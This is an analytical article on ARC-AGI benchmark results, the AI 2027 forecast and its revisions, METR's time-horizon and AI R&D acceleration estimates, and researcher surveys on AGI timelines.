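ARC Prize had planned, with good reason, to keep special harnesses off its official leaderboard. In its early tests, a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. By September, however, ARC Prize was reporting two results for each leading model, one with a standard harness that carries forward only the notes the model saves and one with a "provider adapter" that also preserves its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard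 harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, states the obvious objection too strongly. The adapter contains no advice about the games, and a person who had to forget her reasoning after every move would do badly too. Sol with both settings had reached only 38.3%, on easier games, so most of the rise to 99.9% came from a better model. The standard result is still useful for comparing companies, because every model is tested with the same form of memory.

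The table gives the main results for all three versions. Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of commercial models. For ARC-AGI-3, each cost is the total bill divided by the 55 games in the test.

| Date | Version | System | Score | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Contest winner | about 20% | – |
| 2024 | 1 | Contest winner | 53.5% | – |
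| Dec 2024 | 1 | o3, within the cost limit | 75.7% | about $20 |
| Dec 2024 | 1 | o3, 172 times the computing | 87.5% | thousands of dollars |
| 2025 | 2 | Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| Dec 2025 | 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Dec 2025 | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro with software from Poetiq | 54% | about $30 |
| Dec 2026 | 2 | Contest winner | 91.25% | – |
| Mar 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
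| Jul 2026 | 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Sep 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | $475 |
| Sep 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% | $342 |
| Dec 2026 | 3 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard harness | 81.2% | – |
| Dec 2026 | 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider adapter | 100% | – |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures for December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, behind Fable 5.2. The best contest entry on the games had to run offline and scored 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for the games version remains unclaimed.

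Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. That is efficient learning in one sense, but the score doesn't count how much a model thinks between actions. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $20 a game ($115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved), while Astra cost seventeen times as much at its best. Chollet's 2019 formula is even less favorable to Astra, because its denominator includes everything the model learned in training, which is vastly more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

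### How the leading systems work

The oldest method is to generate many programs and keep those that reproduce the example pairs. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and scored 50% on a public set. GPT-4o scored about 5% when it answered directly. Greenblatt's method is close to what Chollet wanted, which was for a neural network to propose programs and a computer to test them.

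In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used a program search with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the 2025 contest winner, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The composition is explicit and readable, but people wrote the pattern detectors that guide it, so some of the intelligence is theirs.

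Test-time training, which won the 2024 and 2025 contests, changes the network itself for the puzzles in front of it. In a common form, the program hides the output of one example pair and trains the network to predict it from the others:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i -\log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \{(x_j, y_j)\}_{j\neq i}\big)$$

Here x and y are the input and output grids, and θ is the network's weights. Because three examples are so few, the program also rotates and reflects the grids, which gives eight versions of each, and swaps their colours. The 2025 winner, NVIDIA's NVARC team, used this method with a 4-billion-parameter model and a large set of artificial puzzles.

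Much smaller networks also do surprisingly well. CompressARC, one of the results collected by ARC Prize (2025), has 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone, and it solves 20% of one ARC-AGI-1 set. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. These systems learn from very little data, as Chollet's definition requires, but none of them writes a program. The rule is somewhere in the weights, so it is hard to tell whether the network built it from reusable parts.

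In a refinement loop, a general model repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it against the puzzle's examples and revises it. The company Poetiq used one to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, at nearly forty times the cost per puzzle. The loop requires a way to check solutions, which the examples provide, much as Lean did for AlphaProof.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had general models write each game's rules as a program. The harness tests the program against every move so far, and the model uses it to plan before acting. NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% on the same public games with Claude Opus 5, which scored 30% without NVIDIA's agent system. Scores on the public games are weak evidence of general ability, because developers can study those games. ARC Prize released software that gets 100% by replaying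 human moves.

Astra's behaviour on the hidden games is better evidence. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning and tracking the state of play. Chollet had asked for much of this, but he expected it to need a new kind of system, and Astra is a general model.

One part of his plan, a growing library of program parts, is still mostly missing. Eric Pang's entry in the 2025 contest built up such a library as it went, but a commercial model normally starts each new game without any parts it worked out in the last one. GPT-4 and GPT-5 had the same gap in long-term storage on the Hendrycks list.

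### Ndea and Chollet's dates

Chollet and Knoop started a company called Ndea in January 2025 to build the full system, with program search guided by deep learning and a library that keeps growing. They hope to use it to speed up scientific discovery. None of the leading entries above came from Ndea. Matching Astra's scores with a tiny fraction of its training data would be a strong result for Ndea, since Chollet's approach ought to be more efficient. Matching them with a large pretrained model would give little evidence of whether the approach was necessary.

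In 2025 he said that he had shortened his own estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, because reasoning models had begun to adapt to problems that were new to them. That puts his date at around 2030, not far from the dates of people who think scaling is enough.

Chollet used low ARC scores as evidence against AGI by 2030. When he launched ARC Prize in June 2024, the claim on its website that progress towards AGI had stalled rested mainly on years of low scores. A ten-year estimate at that point meant about 2034. Within six months, o3's results had removed most of that evidence, and he changed his date in response.

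The same thing happened faster with the third version. In March 2026 ARC Prize cited scores below 1% and wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation and paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach". Astra reached 99.9% less than six months later. Innovation of that kind is harder than solving the games, so the statement may still be true, but the low scores no longer support it.

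### Whether a replaced benchmark still counts

Critics complain that ARC Prize replaces each version of the puzzles when AI beats it and then says AGI has not arrived. The first version lasted about five years, the second 21 months and the third less than six months.

Chollet replies that he never meant success on any one version to show that AGI had arrived. Willison quotes his description of the first as "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". Chollet wrote that a system that failed it had almost no ability to adapt to anything new, while passing showed only that this ability was above zero. Each later version tests something that was still missing, such as combining several rules or exploring without instructions. In his view, AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

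This reply is consistent with his 2019 definition, and it sets a condition that could prove him wrong, which may be tested soon. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, about the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than just applying known ones. Most people rarely invent anything on request. If members of the public can't pass the new test after a few minutes of play, it will no longer measure the gap Chollet described, and its designers will have come close to admitting that they can't find one. If people can pass it and models can't, his reply will have held up for one more version of the test.

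There are also reasons to discount high scores. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own number code for colours, in which 3 is green, although the prompt never mentioned it. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data. For the third version, the designers made the hidden games deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes memorising harder. A company could still train a model on thousands of generated games of the same general type, and a high score alone can't rule that out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related worry that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle more than general intelligence.

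That worry also applies to low scores. For five years they showed that language models were bad at unfamiliar puzzles, and sceptics were right to take this seriously. But many people also used the scores to judge how long the problem would take to fix, and the scores gave no information about that.

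## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has tried to forecast how long the whole route to AGI will take, including the time needed to fix weaknesses such as the one ARC-AGI exposed. It expects AI to do much of the remaining work. The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through the next few years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Eli Lifland, who did much of the forecasting, ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. *AI 2027* is probably the most detailed argument that known methods are enough to reach AGI.

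### From coding to everything else

In the AI 2027 scenario, agents built by a fictional company called OpenBrain are unreliable in 2025 but keep getting better at writing code. By early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast with the agents as it would without them, and in early 2027 the agents almost fully automate coding. They then take over the rest of AI research, and each improvement makes them faster at finding the next. Within about a year of automating coding, the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Robots and factories multiply only after that, in 2028.

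In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains why he and his coauthors chose 2027. When they started writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo felt that models were already very good at most things except long-horizon agency, the ability to keep making progress on a task over many steps. He thought developers mainly had to train them for that.

Even if language models learn far too little from each example, as Chollet says, Kokotajlo's argument only requires present methods to produce an automated AI researcher, which can then look for a fix. He doesn't have to show that scaling will solve the problem. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo predicts that data inefficiency and similar limits will "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerates. He could therefore accept that AGI probably needs a new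 advance and still expect AGI soon, provided the advance doesn't take long to find.

The group forecasts several milestones that people often confuse. A leading AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group uses "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

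### What a time horizon measures

The group's early forecasts of coding automation relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. Researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, have an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to the agent's results. One way to write the curve is

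$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and the agent's success rate can vary widely among two-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so length is only part of what makes a task hard. The people timed were also new to each task, as a new hire would be, and someone who knew the project might finish a two-hour task much sooner.

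In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They have since doubled around every four months. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its horizon. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices about what to measure on an open-ended research task.

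*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest results, which include much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continues on work that a program can check, but models do worse where success is harder to define. AI designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

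METR's time horizon trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but with a four-month doubling time, that would move the trend's dates by only about five months. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

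The biggest difficulty for a forecaster is that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three years until early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered it to one year. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Horizons also vary by field. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to tasks such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at different levels. It expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

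### A forecast with three numbers

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, proposed a simpler method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u₀ today, the excess doubles every d months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

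$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The other rows of the table each change one number.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at automated coder | Wait | Arrival |
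|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the forecast date by only four months. This low sensitivity is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where the threshold was largely guesswork. The date depends much more on the doubling time and present uplift, neither of which is well known.

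The doubling time comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, which came out near the end of the period, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo uses 5 months because he also defers to colleagues who sense slower growth. Staff probably exaggerate the uplift, but if they always report twice the true excess, for example, this doesn't affect the doubling time. The exaggeration would distort the result only if it grew from one survey to the next.

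Estimates of present uplift are further apart. A METR study in February found speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated an uplift of more than 2x, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

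The group's full model combines forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue, and all three gave similar dates. The group found this agreement somewhat encouraging, though the inputs may all reflect the same recent success of coding agents.

### Five sets of dates

The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates. The April 2026 dates for TED-AI are approximate because the group reported only that the dates had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

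| Forecast made | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland | TED-AI, Kokotajlo | TED-AI, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |

In April 2025 the group used a slightly different coding milestone, the superhuman coder, and Lifland's median for it was 2030. In November 2026 the group focused on the superhuman AI researcher instead, so those dates can't go in the same columns.

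Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had already moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 in early 2024. Both moved their forecasts later during 2025. Kokotajlo said in November that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Lifland had corrected the group's forecasting model in July and had seen evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down.

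The revisions reversed direction in 2026, and the forecasts moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Coding agents had also become very popular, and Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February. The August update made smaller changes. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

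In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The largest change came three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). By 10 November, all the authors thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

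### The reported delay to 2034

Kokotajlo moved his AGI date later, but by much less than the shift from 2027 to 2034 that newspapers reported around the start of 2026. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors in articles by the Guardian, the Independent and others.

The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI (their mode), but their medians were later. For example, someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029 has a mode of 2027 but a median at the end of 2029. The newspapers compared the old mode with a date from the group's new website. By default, that site set every parameter to Lifland's median value, so the date wasn't Kokotajlo's. It also wasn't exactly a median, because running a model on median parameters can give a different date from the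 median of many simulated runs.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. The AI 2027 team is partly to blame for the confusion, since they admit they hadn't displayed their old medians or new modes very prominently. They had also kept 2027 in the story after Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028. Lifland told AXRP that moving the events to a later year would have taken a lot of rewriting.

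### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The November revision relied most on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free tokens. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

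| Quantity | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Pace if the data include all developers' models | 1.4x |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | perhaps 80% |

Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of the 0.9 increase in METR's figure of 1.9 gives roughly the same result. They calculate that this speedup puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Using a different measure, they had judged in August that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

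METR would not be surprised if the true pace were as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x, and the 80% figure is a guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. The visible data also fit other accounts. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's graph and gets a good match with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that public models alone could fit one jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

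In Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, a 1.7x acceleration by November had less than a 4% chance. To update the model, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, and also tried several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7x acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
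| Extending the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on data from a single company. The February date also depends on treating METR's 1.7x figure as exact. A filter that allowed for METR's margin of error would keep more of the slower futures, because the model had assigned them a much higher probability before filtering. The authors' own forecasts are later than February, and they got slower results when they also required the model to match an acceleration of only 1.2x in May.

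### What it would take to double the pace

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, explains why an overall doubling would be remarkable. In her post *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress comes from larger training runs and from better software, and AI speeds up only the software. If software normally supplies a share f of progress, the speed-up k that it needs for total progress to double satisfies

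$$(1-f) + f k = 2, \qquad k = 1 + \frac{1}{f}$$

For f between a half and two-thirds, k is between 3 and 2.5, which matches Cotra's estimate. Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must work k² times as fast. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and arrives at four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff reported a 12x speed-up in informal polls.

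Tadepalli (2026) finds such numbers implausible in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, although he at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. This fits a rule that working k times as fast is worth having k² times as many people, since 2% of the staff working seven times as fast would then match the whole staff. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount to keep frontier AI. By the same rule, AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. However, the question compared frontier AI with the older GPT-5.2, not with no AI, so the 1.3x figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

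He also suggests another cause for the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it, but didn't rule out faster growth in computation for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if computation for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, total progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more experiments to run. Google DeepMind's return to the frontier also makes him doubt the importance of AI uplift, because its published results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's.

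Controlled experiments could settle part of this. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured goal, but the figure doesn't depend on people's estimates of their own productivity.

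### From AI research to all cognitive work

Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR's study of how far AI is automating AI research, even if exactly right, gives no evidence about the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI. People with long timelines usually expect that step to be slow because AI companies would have to collect data in other fields.

The AI Futures Project treats language models' need for so much data as one more research problem. A human expert can learn a new profession from far less data than a language model needs, so a better learning method must be possible. Automated researchers could look for one and test candidates on small models, using little compute. Lifland said in January that he thought his group's model made this stage too slow, partly because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

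It is harder to check whether a method that learns efficiently from text also produces a good surgeon or negotiator. METR's November results give Tadepalli some support on this point, since the models lagged on judgement even within AI research. A forecaster could therefore accept the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still expect TED-AI several years later.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

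Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo about the likelihood of what he calls a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps making AI research more efficient with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, and fits perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years, whereas Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation may well include physical jobs, so comparing that date with Kokotajlo's dates for TED-AI makes their disagreement look larger than it is.

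Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. He thinks METR's report greatly strengthens the case for the first stage. On the second, he thinks the report refutes economists who expected a shortage of computing power to prevent any large speed-up, though the shortage could still limit progress later. Overall, he updates strongly on how soon AI research will be automated, but only moderately on whether progress will then keep accelerating.

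Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, considers the loop far too weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simple series shows what this means. If each unit of progress leads to r further units through better AI research, the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r} \qquad \text{for } r<1$$

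and it grows without limit if r is 1 or more. A loop five times too weak has r = 0.2 and adds only 25% to the original progress. Naam wrote this in September, and part of his argument was that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report is evidence against that part, though a faster pace for a year could come from a one-off gain with r still below 1. He warned that he could be wrong and that the subject needs better data.

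### Benchmarks and work inside the companies

In November, Naam returned to the subject in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares forecast time horizons with new data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI completes real research tasks. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The AI 2027 scenario's horizons were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

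METR had warned against treating its horizons as a measure of ordinary work, which is messier than its tests and relies on knowledge of the project. A fixed gap would also matter less than the ratios suggest, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied. If this continues, moving the forecast dates later by a fixed amount will not correct them.

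Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a similar disagreement between Lifland and the startup Mechanize. Two forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores but have very different timelines if one doubts that benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI. A correct forecast of next year's scores would then be little evidence of which forecaster is right about AGI.

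### Where data from the physical world comes in

Neither a superhuman AI researcher nor TED-AI has to handle objects, so the scenario can leave robots until 2028. Physical data matters to these milestones only if cognitive work depends on it, as LeCun believes, or if progress in other fields has to wait for measurements that only laboratories, clinics or factories can supply.

An extension of Cotra's calculation shows how much such a wait could slow progress. With researchers and experiments as equal inputs, making the researchers ten times as fast speeds up progress by √10, or about 3.2 times. If real-world data is a third equal input and its supply grows no faster, the speed-up falls to the cube root of 10, or about 2.2. Kokotajlo would reply that automated researchers will learn to extract more from each measurement. That is plausible for drug screening, where a better model can reduce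 the number of tests, but less so for a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to control robots for simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, so his late date for AGI doesn't depend on slow progress in robotics. If he is right, sceptics who thought language-based AI would stall for lack of physical skill will have a much weaker case, and the debate over AGI dates will be about whether AI research can keep speeding itself up.

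## Surveys of researchers and forecasting panels

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few people who work together and share a model. Surveys collect the views of hundreds or thousands of researchers, most of whom have no such model. The survey dates tend to be much later, often around 2050, but depend heavily on how the organisers word the question and combine the answers.

### AAAI's question about current approaches

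Sceptics of language models often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey drew 475 respondents from the society's wider community and appeared in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research, alongside chapters by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). Of those asked, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

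The question doesn't specify a year, so a respondent who chose "very unlikely" might expect the missing advance next year or next century. That answer supports the first step of the sceptic's argument, that a new advance is necessary, but not the second, that it will take a long time. People in AAAI's majority could therefore have median dates for AGI before or after 2035.

It is also unclear what respondents took "current approaches" to mean. During AAAI's study, which ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, OpenAI released its first reasoning model and announced o3. The report's chapter on reasoning lists "large reasoning models" alongside neurosymbolic methods as research that might fix the weaknesses of pretrained models. Someone who thought the question was about larger pretrained models could have correctly answered "unlikely", since reinforcement learning then supplied much of the progress.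 The word "scaling" is similarly ambiguous. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 through the ordinary algorithmic improvements developers make every year could also have said that scaling alone was unlikely to be enough.

Some press reports narrowed the survey question. According to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76% of the 475 respondents doubted that scaling up large language models would achieve AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrows the question in the same way in its title. AAAI's wording also covers robotics and computer vision, so it doesn't measure what respondents thought about language models alone.

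The figure of 475 respondents may be misleading too, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered on reasoning and 31% on embodied AI (AI with a body that acts in the world). Another chapter, AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, reports a share of 36% for its own theme. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% represents between 110 and 200 people. Random error would then be below about seven percentage points, but the result could still be skewed if people with strong opinions about AGI were the ones who picked the theme.

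Two other results bear more directly on the alleged gaps in language models. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which is close to Marcus's position. It is hard to know what "half" would mean in practice. Four months after the report came out, OpenAI's model reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad without tools. Of those who answered on embodied AI, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but 74% of the same group said the theme was relevant to their own work, and AAAI warns readers about this self-selection. According to the chapter, an agent can't learn to act by passively taking in text or video, which is close to Spiegel's argument, but there are "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to embodied agents that match people.

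Researchers can doubt present methods and still be confident that AGI will come. Tech Brew (2025) reported on another 2025 survey of AI researchers, in which 51% said AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. That question did not specify a date either.

### AI Impacts' surveys since 2016

Researchers were predicting high-level machine intelligence near the middle of the century well before ChatGPT. In a survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

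The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It asks people who have recently published at leading AI conferences when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents have to assume that science continues without major disruption, ignore tasks where being human is itself the point, such as serving on a jury, and judge feasibility rather than adoption. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this a very high bar and points out that "every task" includes physical ones.

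A second version of the question is when machines could carry out every human occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2023 results and compares them with those of the previous survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, every task | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
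| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | about 14% | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, even though GPT-3 was released in that time. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The expected wait fell from 38 years to 24.

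New wording can't explain the change, since the questions stayed almost the same, but a different sample might. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, as in 2016. In 2023 it drew on six venues, so some of the 13-year change could reflect the opinions of the people it added. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues might have shown whether dates were already moving, but they had reworded the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so most of their results can't be compared with those of the other surveys.

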